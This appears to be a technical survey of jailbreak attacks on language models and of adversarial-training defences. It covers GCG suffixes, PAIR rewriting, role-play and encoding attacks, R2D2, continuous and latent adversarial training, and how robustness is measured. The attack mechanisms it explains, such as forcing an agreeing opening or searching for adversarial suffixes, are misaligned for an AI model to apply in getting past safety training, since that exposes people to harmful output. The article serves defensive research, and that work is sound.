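# Adversarial training against jailbreak prompts: token-level and semantic attacks, and what robustness tests show

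## Jailbreak prompts, and how defences against them are trained and scored

A jailbreak prompt is an input that makes a language model produce content its developers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. Users began sharing such prompts on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and researchers have since found ways to generate them automatically. Developers have responded with adversarial training, which adds attacks to the training data of the model itself or of a separate detector that screens the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers first developed this technique for image classifiers. Published results often give a high detection rate or a low attack success rate for the defended system, but the tests differ widely, and some provide little evidence of how well the defence handles attacks that were not in its training data.

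### How a model learns to refuse

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It learns to do this in pretraining, on a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then show the model prompts paired with good answers and adjust its weights to make those answers more probable. The model learns to refuse if some of the pairs join a harmful prompt to a polite refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that it was enough for about 5% of the training pairs to be of this kind for the model to answer roughly 95% of toxic prompts safely. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring model rates them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely.

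A model trained this way can end up answering or refusing based on how a request is worded. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give an example from OpenAI's o3. Asked for the electrical figures for setting off a pyrotechnic charge at a distance, the model answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, and refused when the same request was worded more bluntly. Their remedy, which OpenAI built into GPT-5, is to score the answer instead of the request. The reward is $r = h \cdot s$, where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is compliance with the safety policy, each between 0 and 1. An unsafe answer scores zero however helpful it is, and a bare refusal scores low. In a controlled comparison, this made answers safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe as before on openly malicious requests. The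 test prompts came from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, though, so the comparison does not measure resistance to deliberate attack.

### Why some prompts get round the training

The account that most later work starts from is that of Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, who proposed two causes.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" attributes successful jailbreaks to two causes. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. If an instruction gets the model to open its answer in an agreeing tone, a refusal becomes an unlikely continuation, because ordinary text rarely agrees and then refuses. The second cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to interpret a request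 in an unusual encoding without having learned to refuse harmful requests in that encoding.

Wei and colleagues tried 30 attack methods on the leading models of the time, using 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' own red-teaming (organised attempts to make a model misbehave). Forcing GPT-4 to begin its reply with agreement worked on 22% of the requests, compared with 6% for a neutral greeting. When the requests were encoded, the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear replies 91% of the time. GPT-4 could read them and gave harmful answers to 34%, so its greater capability made it more vulnerable to this attack. Wei and colleagues argued from this that scale alone would not fix these problems, because larger models keep gaining abilities that safety training has not covered, and because the conflict between aims is part of the training objective itself.

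Their result for Anthropic's Claude v1.3 bears most directly on adversarial training. There was evidence that Anthropic had trained this model to refuse harmful role play, and a popular role-play template that worked on 75% of the 32 requests with GPT-4 worked on none with Claude. But at least one of the other attacks succeeded on every request, so the training had blocked one family of attacks without blocking others.

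Researchers have since looked for the two causes inside models. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studies attacks that write an agreeing opening directly into the model's answer. The experiment blocked the early part of the answer from attending to that opening. In a model with no safety training, this reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. The opening's effect therefore comes mostly from ordinary text continuation, as the competing-objectives account assumes, though most of the models were small.

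Wei and colleagues' two causes are still useful terms, but other findings suggest that they do not divide attacks cleanly into two groups. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that some jailbreaks weaken the internal signal for refusing while the model still represents the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) finds that the effect varies by attack. While the model reads the prompt, a well-known role-play attack suppresses the refusal signal and leaves the harm signal intact, while an attack that disguises requests as program code suppresses both. PAIR, an automated rewriting method, lowers the harm signal even as refusal becomes active. In the role-play and PAIR cases, both signals return strongly once the answer is under way, too late to change its course.

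Newer ways of training refusals have made jailbreaks less successful but have not stopped them. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train three open base models to refuse: plain supervised fine-tuning, the same with written reasoning before each decision, and preference optimisation, which contrasts a preferred answer with a rejected one. For Llama-3.1-8B, preference optimisation cut successful attacks on a benchmark of 420 prompts from 65.5% to 1.2%. That benchmark alone would overstate the model's robustness, because 2,000 more varied adversarial prompts still succeeded 21.8% of the time. On those prompts, the success rate was 47.8% with plain fine-tuning and 55.5% before any refusal training. Preference optimisation also used a different training set, so the method may not account for all of the improvement.

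### Token-level and semantic attacks

Jailbreaks differ in what the attacker searches over. A token-level attack searches for a string to add to the harmful request. A semantic attack, which many papers call prompt-level, looks for a different way of putting the whole request. *MIXAT* (2025), a paper on adversarial training, writes both as the same maximisation over different sets:

$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{s \in V^k} \log P(\hat{y} \mid x \oplus s) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = \arg\max_{x' \in R(x)} \log P(\hat{y} \mid x')$$

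Here $x$ is the request and $\hat{y}$ is the harmful answer the attacker wants. On the left, $V^k$ is the set of all strings of $k$ tokens, and $\oplus$ means appending the string to the request. On the right, $R(x)$ is the set of all rewordings of the request.

The standard token-level attack is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It starts from an arbitrary suffix and swaps tokens one after another, using the model's gradients to find changes that would help. The resulting suffix usually looks like gibberish. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (Najmuldeen and Mousavi, 2026) explains that the search raises the probability of a fixed opening that agrees to the request, rather than of a whole harmful answer, and so exploits the competition between objectives by brute computation.

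PAIR, introduced by Chao, Robey and colleagues in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), needs no gradients. One language model writes a candidate prompt, the target model answers, a judge scores the answer, and the attacking model uses the score to revise its prompt. The formula on the right is an idealisation here, since PAIR uses only the answers and their scores, never the probability of $\hat{y}$. Chao and colleagues allowed PAIR at most 90 queries per request, compared with about 256,000 for GCG. PAIR broke the open model Vicuna on 88% of requests and GCG on 56%. Against Llama 2, the rates were only 4% and 2%.

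The two searches leave different traces, and a defence can come to depend on them. An audit from August 2026, by Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, therefore defines "semantic" by traces. A jailbreak is semantic if it meets two conditions:

- it is fluent text, with a perplexity (a measure of how improbable a reference model finds the wording) in the range of ordinary writing;
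- it contains no compact run of tokens whose removal would disarm it, because the harmful content is what the prompt as a whole says.

A GCG prompt normally consists of a plain harmful request followed by a suffix of improbable text. Without the suffix, the model would refuse the request.

Researchers disagree about where the boundary between token-level and semantic attacks lies. Pratap and colleagues class PAIR as token-level, along with AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, because the outputs of all these automated methods tend to be statistically odd, fragile and concentrated in one region of the prompt. *MIXAT* lists both PAIR and AutoDAN as prompt-level, and Chao and colleagues describe PAIR's output as semantic and human-readable. Pratap and colleagues' case looks weak on this point. The perplexity figure they cite, above 1,000 for nearly 90% of strings, is for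 GCG alone, and a typical PAIR prompt is a fluent rewrite with no detachable suffix, so it would seem to pass their own two-part test.

The name AutoDAN is also confusing because two unrelated methods share it. *ForgeDAN* (2025) distinguishes the genetic method from one that uses gradients to choose tokens but keeps the text readable. The gradient-based method searches at the token level, but its prompts look more like those of a semantic attack.

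Other papers classify jailbreaks differently. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts them into seven families by mechanism, including impersonation, persuasion and encoding. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, excludes both gradient-optimised prompts and prompts from iterative attacker models, on the ground that each is tied to the model used to find it. This groups GCG with PAIR, but the distinction is between attacks computed for one target and attacks that transfer between models. The choice of classification affects how a test result is interpreted. A defence that stops PAIR has passed a semantic test under MIXAT's classification, but under the audit's it has not been tested against any semantic attack.

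### Retraining the model or adding a detector

A developer can defend against jailbreaks by changing the model's weights so that it refuses more of them, or by placing a detector before or after an unchanged model. When the detector flags an input or an answer, the system returns a stock refusal. Detectors are easy to add and replace, but they require extra computation on every request and can only flag content they can decode. Wei and colleagues noted that a weak filter will pass an encoded request on to a model that can decode it when the filter cannot.

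Either kind of defence can learn from a fixed collection of known attacks. Adversarial training in the full sense repeats two steps. The inner step searches for the input that works best as an attack on the current model. The outer step adjusts the weights so that this input no longer works, typically by making the harmful answer less likely and a refusal more likely. Training also includes ordinary examples to keep the model useful. The search then starts again on the updated model.

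The inner step can search over suffixes, rewordings, or changes to the embeddings, the vectors the model uses to represent tokens. Searching over embeddings takes far less computation but generally yields points that correspond to no real words. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) concludes from a decade of work on image classifiers that training on precomputed attacks fails quickly against a determined attacker, and that only training that runs the search inside the loop has given meaningful robustness. Even then, the robustness covers only the space of attacks that the search explored. This is a serious limit for language models because nobody knows how to search the space of all rewordings.

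### The rates

Papers on jailbreak defences often report four rates. Suppose a detector screens requests before they reach a model, and testers send this system 100 harmful requests, each written as a jailbreak, and 1,000 harmless ones. The counts below are invented.

| Rate | What the testers count | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | The detector flags 80 of the 100 attacks | 80% |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | 12 of the 100 harmful requests end in an answer that a judge counts as harmful | 12% |
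| False-positive rate | The detector flags 20 of the 1,000 harmless requests | 2% |
| Over-refusal | The model refuses 49 of the 980 harmless requests that reach it | 5% |

Twenty attacks get past the detector here, but the model refuses eight of them. The underlying model can therefore contribute a good deal to a low attack success rate (ASR). Of 1,000 users with harmless requests, 69 get no answer, which neither the 2% nor the 5% rate shows alone.

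Papers also differ in which jailbreak attempts they count when computing detection rates. For a monitor that watches whole conversations, Pratap and colleagues count only successful jailbreaks, which is a stricter test of the monitor's usefulness than counting all attempts. *BELLS-O* checks whether a detector flags a jailbreak, but not whether the jailbreak works on any model. A detector's score may therefore include prompts that would have failed anyway.

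Attack success rate (ASR) is the easiest of the four to misread. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that, despite its name, it usually measures the share of harmful requests on which the attacker succeeded, not the share of attacks that succeeded. It therefore depends heavily on the number of tries per request. If a single try succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ independent tries succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. At $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$, that is 98%.

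In a real comparison, one attack scored 89% and GCG 31% on the same model, but the first attack had 392 sampled answers per request to choose from, while GCG had one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests without a jailbreak to a small Llama 2 model, 50 times each, with sampling set to be very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success, close to the 88% that an earlier study had reported for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. Some of those requests were harmless to begin with, as they note, so neither percentage is a clean measure of danger. The judge, often another language model, also makes errors when scoring answers.

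Over-refusal should be reported alongside ASR because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, give the example of someone asking where to "shoot a good photo", a harmless question that shares a verb with a harmful one. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace such errors to the harmful prompts in the training data, which also contain harmless phrasing that the model learns to refuse. In the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, plain fine-tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusals on 250 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts from 6.0% to 59.6%. But Gemma-2-9B with written reasoning refused only 0.8% of them, although 38.6% of the varied adversarial prompts still succeeded against it.

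### Static, held-out and adaptive tests

The same rate means different things depending on how the testers chose their attacks. A static test uses a fixed set of prompts made without regard to the defence. If the defence fails, the result is informative, because an attacker need only copy prompts already in circulation. Pratap and colleagues rely on this when they describe their own attacker as non-adaptive, since a defence's failure against public prompts can hardly be blamed on an unfairly clever attacker. Passing the test shows at most that the defence stops those prompts and others much like them. Many of them worked against older models, and the defence's developers may have trained on them or on close variants.

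A held-out test measures generalisation by using attacks that were kept out of training. How much it can show depends on how far those attacks differ from the training attacks, which depends in turn on the disputed question of how to categorise them. *MIXAT* trains on persuasive rewordings and shifted embeddings, and its tests include PAIR and GCG. PAIR also rewords the request, so it is closer to the training attacks than GCG, whose suffixes are less like anything in the training text. Good results on both would be evidence that the defence transfers to those two methods, but would not show how it handles an attack designed by someone who has studied it.

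In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence, changes the attack in response to it and has a generous budget. Wei and colleagues used "adaptive" for a weaker test, in which the attacker could choose any of 28 ready-made attacks for each request. Nasr and colleagues set a much higher standard. Their attackers tune the search to the particular defence and have so much computing power that a defence does not count as secure if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours. They used such attacks to get past 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Even an adaptive test cannot prove robustness, because the next attacker may have a better idea. In their view, the most it can show is that a serious attempt to break the defence failed, and the value of that result depends on how hard the attackers tried and how much access they had.

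## R2D2 and continuous adversarial training: learning from token-level attacks

Full adversarial training needs new attacks throughout training, which at first took too much computation for language models. GCG takes about 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), to find one suffix for a model with 7 billion parameters, and training needs thousands of suffixes. In 2023, Jain and colleagues trained on a fixed set of attack prompts instead, with poor results. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) then introduced R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), an early method that ran the search during training and clearly improved robustness. Later methods kept most of R2D2's objective but replaced its search over tokens with a search over the model's internal numerical representations, which takes much less computation.

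### The objective and its three losses

With image classifiers, the two sides compete over the classifier's loss, a measure of its error:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in T(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $x$ is an image with correct label $y$, and $T(x)$ is the set of changes the attacker may make to it. The maximisation is the inner step of adversarial training, and the minimisation is the outer step.

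An attacker on a language model usually wants a specific harmful answer $\hat{y}$, rather than any wrong answer. The inner step is therefore the attacker's own search, over a set $B(x)$ of permitted modifications to the request:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x' \in B(x)} \log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x')$$

The outer step then minimises the sum of three losses, averaged over the training examples:

$$\underbrace{-\log\big(1-p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x^*)\big)}_{\text{away}} \;\; \underbrace{-\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x^*)}_{\text{toward}} \;\; \underbrace{-\,\log p_\theta(v \mid u)}_{\text{utility}}$$

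The away loss is high when the harmful answer is likely. The toward loss is high when the refusal, now written $y$, is unlikely. The utility loss, which uses an ordinary prompt $u$ and a good answer $v$, is high when the model has become worse at ordinary conversation.

Suppose a model gives the harmful answer to a request a probability of 0.02 without a suffix. The inner search finds a suffix that raises this to 0.60 and leaves the refusal with 0.25. The table below gives the losses, in natural logarithms, before and after one weight update, and for a model that has learned to refuse everything. The probabilities are invented, and a real update would change them much less.

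| | Before the update | After the update | Model that refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the harmful answer, with suffix | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Probability of the refusal, with suffix | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Probability of the good answer to an ordinary prompt | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Away loss | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Toward loss | 1.39 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Utility loss | 1.20 | 1.24 | 4.61 |
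| Total | 3.51 | 1.57 | 4.64 |

The update makes this suffix much less effective and barely affects the ordinary answer. On the new weights, the search might find another suffix that brings the harmful answer back up to 0.35, and the next update would train the model against that suffix. A model that refuses everything has away and toward losses near zero, but its utility loss is so large that its total loss is higher than before any training. Without the utility loss, refusing everything would be close to the best solution.

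The exact form of the away loss matters. R2D2's version flattens out once the harmful answer is improbable, so it stops lowering that answer's probability. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, minimise $\log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x^*)$ instead. This loss has no lower bound, so they add cut-offs to keep training from reducing the away and toward losses too far. They also tried R2D2's version in their own method, but could not find a model that was both robust and reasonably useful.

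### R2D2: suffixes that change along with the model

R2D2 saves computation by keeping its suffixes from one training step to the next. A suffix that worked against the model a few updates ago is usually a good starting point for attacking it now, so a few more GCG steps can replace a search from scratch. Training goes as follows:

1. Set up a pool of 180 test cases, each pairing an attack prompt with the harmful answer it aims for.
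2. Draw eight cases at random and run five steps of GCG on each, against the model's current weights.
3. Compute the away and toward losses on those eight cases and the utility loss on ordinary conversations, then update the weights.
4. Return to step 2. After every 50 updates, reset a random 20% of the pool so that the suffixes stay varied.

Mazeika and colleagues ran 500 updates on the base version of Mistral 7B, which took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. R2D2 refreshed attacks 4,000 times. Computing a new attack from scratch each time, at 20 minutes per attack, would have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours. However, each test case got only about 110 GCG steps over the whole run, and those steps were spread over a changing model and interrupted by resets.

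*HarmBench* is also a benchmark, with 510 harmful behaviours for testing attacks and defences. In its original comparison of 33 models, GCG succeeded on 5.9% of attempts against the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat. Across all the attacks, only those two Llama models had lower average attack success rates than the R2D2 model. The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, while the comparable Mistral 7B Instruct scored 6.5.

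Every attack in the comparison succeeded less often against the model trained with R2D2 than against a similar model trained without it. The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP, which both rewrite prompts. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need to include several kinds of attack to produce robustness that generalises.

These results describe one finished model. Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, repeated R2D2 on Mistral 7B and tested the model at several points during training. They used the same GCG suffixes at each point, and at three points they also computed new attacks against the model at that stage. The last column of the table gives refusals on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

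| Training step | GCG, fixed suffixes | GCG, new suffixes | AutoDAN (genetic), new prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 15.8% | 66.4% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 27.0% | 22.8% |

At step 50 the model looked perfectly robust, but it gave no useful answer to any of 60 harmless prompts. By step 500, human raters judged 25% of its answers to those prompts clearly helpful, but GCG attacks were succeeding again. The fixed suffixes made the later versions look far safer than they were. At step 250, the fixed suffixes succeeded 3.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% for suffixes computed against that version.

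The gap between 61.3% here and the original 5.9% is harder to explain. Mazeika and colleagues also ran GCG directly against their trained model, so the type of test does not explain the gap. Lan and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They also gave the away and toward losses half weight and trained with a single random seed. Their run suggests that R2D2's results depend a good deal on such settings and on when training stops, though it does not overturn the original result.

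Lan and colleagues also edited the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it reads a prompt. At step 500, removing three directions from one layer's activations reduced the success of the fixed suffixes from 25.0% to zero. It also raised refusals of safe prompts from 22.8% to 96.8% and cut the share of clearly helpful answers from 25% to 3%. In this model, a small set of directions affected refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, and Lan and colleagues found no way in this experiment to increase one without the other.

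### Perturbing embeddings instead of tokens

Xhonneux and colleagues kept the objective but changed what the inner search may modify. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), leaves the words of the harmful request as they are and shifts the embedding of each token slightly. If the request has tokens $v_1, \dots, v_n$ with embeddings $E(v_1), \dots, E(v_n)$, the model receives

$$E(v_1)+\delta_1, \;\dots,\; E(v_n)+\delta_n \qquad \text{with } \lVert \delta_i \rVert_2 \le \epsilon \text{ for every } i$$

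The radius $\epsilon$ limits how far each embedding can move. Xhonneux and colleagues set it to between 5% and 10% of the average length of the model's embeddings. The search starts from some small shift and takes ten steps, each in the direction that the gradient indicates will make the harmful answer more probable:

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid E(x)+\delta)\big)$$

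where $\alpha$ is the step size. The outer step then trains the model to refuse despite the shift.

This takes little compute because embeddings can change smoothly. A gradient accurately predicts the effect of a small change, so the search can follow it without trying alternatives. Replacing one token with another is a large change, whose effect the gradient predicts only roughly, so GCG has to run the model on many candidate swaps. With 512 candidates per step, R2D2's five GCG steps need 2,565 forward passes through the model and five backward passes, which compute gradients. CAT needs ten of each, about 128 times fewer passes in total.

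Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that a full R2D2 training run takes at least 299 times as many passes through the model as continuous adversarial training. This is probably too high, because they assume 2,000 R2D2 iterations, while Mazeika and colleagues report 500. Changing only that number lowers the factor to about 75. Pass counts also exaggerate the difference in running time, because they don't account for how many passes a GPU can run in parallel. Even so, a developer can run continuous adversarial training in a small fraction of the 128 GPU-hours that R2D2 took.

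The drawback is that the perturbed input rarely matches any text. A vocabulary's tens of thousands of tokens are single points in a space of thousands of dimensions, and nearly all of that space is empty, so a shift of 5% to 10% of an embedding's length normally ends somewhere between tokens. Small shifts also can't imitate a GCG suffix, which adds whole new tokens to the request. CAT therefore trains on attacks that users can't normally type, and only tests can show whether this protects a model against token-level attacks that were not part of its training.

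Xhonneux and colleagues tested continuous adversarial training on four models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, using GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR on 40 HarmBench requests. All three attacks became less successful against Gemma and Zephyr, but PAIR still succeeded often against Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B. A second version, CAPO, uses preference optimisation and penalises departures from the original model, so it needs no separate set of ordinary conversations. On Phi-3-Mini, CAPO reduced the success rate of all three attacks to zero. However, 40 requests are too few to establish a rate that low, because an attack that succeeds 5% of the time would fail on all 40 in about one test in eight.

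Two further experiments suggest that the perturbations caused the robustness. Fine-tuning Gemma on the same data without them did not make it more robust. Across several versions of Gemma trained with different settings, the loss under embedding attacks had a correlation of 0.99 with the loss under GCG, though this is a small sample from a single model.

The training data left a weakness that better perturbations might not fix. The harmful requests in HarmBench's training set are mostly commands. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their own models and the R2D2 model refused both harmful and harmless requests phrased as commands, but accepted some of them when phrased as polite questions. R2D2 also refused many harmless commands in chat. Widely used tests of knowledge miss this because they leave out chat formatting.

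### Perturbing the hidden layers

Embeddings are only the first internal representation of a prompt. Each later layer of the model computes a new set of vectors, its hidden states, and latent adversarial training perturbs these. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, write the general form as

$$h' = h + \lambda \, \frac{\epsilon}{\lVert \epsilon \rVert_2}$$

where $h$ is the hidden state at a chosen layer, $\epsilon$ is now the direction of the perturbation and $\lambda$ is its size. The inner step finds a direction that makes the model behave harmfully, and the outer step trains it to refuse with the perturbation in place. The aim is to simulate the internal effect of a jailbreak without having to find a prompt that produces it.

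*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) searches for perturbations that make a specific harmful answer more likely, as CAT does. On Llama2-7B-chat, its strongest version matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure. It used over 700 times fewer passes through the model and about 36 times fewer GPU-hours, which are what a developer pays for.

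Adversarial training is also possible without the search. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) found that jailbreaks tend to suppress one direction in the hidden states, which they call the refusal feature. Subtracting the average hidden state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones gives an estimate of this feature. Their method removes it during training to approximate the worst perturbation that a search would find.

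A hidden-state perturbation is even further than a shifted embedding from anything a user can send. It only has to closely match the effects of real jailbreaks inside the model, and how closely it does may vary by type of attack.

### Short training suffixes and long attacks

Theoretical work has tried to explain why this training carries over to attacks outside the training set. Anyone using R2D2 or a similar method has to choose how long the training suffixes should be. Longer suffixes give an attacker more room but make training slower. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that the training length only needs to grow with the square root of the attack length, so if attackers use suffixes four times as long, doubling the training length is enough to keep the same order of protection.

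The proof concerns a transformer with a single layer and linear attention, which is much simpler than a chat model. The transformer reads $N$ solved examples of a regression problem, followed by one unsolved example. Each solved example pairs a vector $x_i$ with a number $y_i = w^\top x_i$, where the hidden vector $w$ changes from problem to problem. The model has to predict the answer to the unsolved example from the solved ones, which is called in-context learning. The attacker appends $M$ more solved examples and may shift each of their vectors by a limited distance to make the prediction as wrong as possible. The appended examples correspond to the tokens of a jailbreak suffix, and the squared prediction error corresponds to the jailbreak's success.

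For a model trained against $M_{\text{train}}$ such examples and attacked with $M_{\text{test}}$, Fu and colleagues prove that

$$\text{error} \;\le\; O(d) + O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right) + O\!\left(N^2 \, \frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the vectors. Only the last term depends on the suffix lengths. Its exponents come from a quantity $\psi(M)$ that measures how much disturbance $M$ shifted examples can cause, and that grows roughly as $M^2/N^2$ while the suffix is no longer than the order of the prompt. The full bound contains $\psi(M_{\text{test}})$ once, in the numerator, because a longer attack does more damage. It contains $\psi(M_{\text{train}})$ squared in the denominator, because the trained model has learned to damp its response to the examples and the error depends on the square of that response. Dividing one by the other gives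 $N^2 M_{\text{test}}^2 / M_{\text{train}}^4$, which stays constant if $M_{\text{train}}$ grows as $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}$.

The result rests on strong assumptions. Training starts from particular weights, continues indefinitely, and minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss instead of the loss itself. The attacker can only append examples, and aims for any wrong prediction rather than a specific one. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, so the actual error may not follow this formula. Nothing in the model represents the meaning of a request, so the theorem also does not cover semantic attacks.

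Fu and colleagues then trained five open chat models with GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. Their training loss had a toward term and a utility term but, unlike R2D2's, no away term. For GCG attacks, the success rate correlated with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on all five models, with coefficients above 0.7, where $M_{\text{test}}$ and $M_{\text{train}}$ are the suffix lengths in the attack and in training. Training with 20-token suffixes lowered the success rate by at least 30% even against attacks six times as long. This training took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 for 50-token suffixes.

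The correlation agrees with the theory but does not show that the square root is the right form. Attack success rises with the length of the attack and falls with the length of the training suffixes, so other ratios of the two lengths would probably correlate with attack success too.

The correlation was less consistent for other suffix attacks. For BEAST and GCQ, which were not used in training, it was significant on only some of the models. On Llama-3-8B, it was 0.26 for BEAST and zero for GCQ. It was mostly absent for AmpleGCG and the gradient-based AutoDAN because training had already reduced their success rates to nearly zero.

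Results were mixed against attacks that do not use a suffix. DeepInception, a ready-made prompt that sets the request inside layers of fiction, succeeded on 76% of requests with the original Vicuna-7B and on none after training with 20-token suffixes. The same training cut PAIR's success rate from 84% to 42%, but with 50-token suffixes the rate was 55%. On Qwen2.5-7B, training with suffixes of only five tokens cut PAIR's success rate from 71% to 20%, and longer ones gave no consistent improvement. Training on suffixes evidently gives some protection against semantic attacks too, but longer suffixes do not increase it. DeepInception may be easier to defend against because it reuses one template, while PAIR keeps rewriting its prompt in response to the model's answers.

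### Why a larger embedding radius can help

The embedding version raises a different theoretical question, because the training attacks and the real attacks happen in different spaces. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, added an embedding matrix to the same simplified transformer. During training, the adversary shifts the embedded examples by up to $\epsilon$. In the test, it shifts the last $M$ of the original examples by up to $\rho$, before they pass through the embedding matrix. The bound on the error is

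$$\text{error} \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{\big(1+M\rho^2/N^2\big)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right) + O(1)$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. A longer or stronger test attack raises the bound through $M$ and $\rho$, while a larger training radius $\epsilon$ lowers it. This formally links training on perturbed embeddings to resisting attacks on the input. If $\sigma_{\min}$ is 1, for instance, doubling $\epsilon$ from 1 to 2 raises the denominator from 2 to 17.

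The bound relies on the same main simplifications as the earlier theorem, including linear attention, a substitute training loss and an attack on the last part of the prompt. It also assumes that the embedding space has no more dimensions than the input space. This assumption is the easiest of these to accept, because in a real model the comparable input space has one dimension for each token in the vocabulary.

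The bound suggests that a larger perturbation radius is always better, but it has no term for the model's ordinary usefulness. When Xhonneux and colleagues varied the radius on Gemma, larger values made the model more robust but lowered its score on a test of general knowledge. At the extreme, the model was highly robust and had no remaining utility. The bound is also easiest to interpret if the singular values are treated as fixed, but they belong to the trained embedding matrix, so they may change with the radius.

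### Refinements in 2026

Three papers from 2026 change different parts of continuous or latent training. In the first, Fu and Wang add a penalty on the spread of the singular values to the CAT objective, because the formula above is smallest when no singular value is very large or very small. They call the result ER-CAT (Embedding Regularized Continuous AT). They compared CAT and ER-CAT on six models, with 100 harmful requests and five tries per jailbreak prompt. The table gives the average success rate of two of the six attacks. The win rate, a measure of usefulness, is the share of answers that a judge model prefers to those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, after a correction for length.

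| Model | GCG success, CAT → ER-CAT | PAIR success, CAT → ER-CAT | Win rate, CAT → ER-CAT | Win rate before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 12.6% → 16.4% | 7.8% → 16.0% | 36.7% → 65.1% | 76.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.4% → 7.6% | 12.2% → 16.2% | 15.8% → 29.1% | 91.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.6% → 15.6% | 13.4% → 4.6% | 67.5% → 65.8% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4% → 2.4% | 5.0% → 3.8% | 45.7% → 29.7% | 86.0% |
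| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% → 16.8% | 15.2% → 13.6% | 77.1% → 74.1% | 91.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 18.0% → 16.0% | 4.4% → 3.6% | 41.8% → 40.4% | 64.0% |

Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT offers a better compromise between robustness and usefulness. That is fair for Llama-2, where both attacks succeed much less often and the win rate hardly changes. On Vicuna and Mistral, ER-CAT recovers usefulness but loses some robustness, and PAIR succeeds twice as often on Vicuna. On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate drops by 16 points, robustness to these two attacks improves only slightly, and the success rate of BEAST rises from 4.4% to 9.0%.

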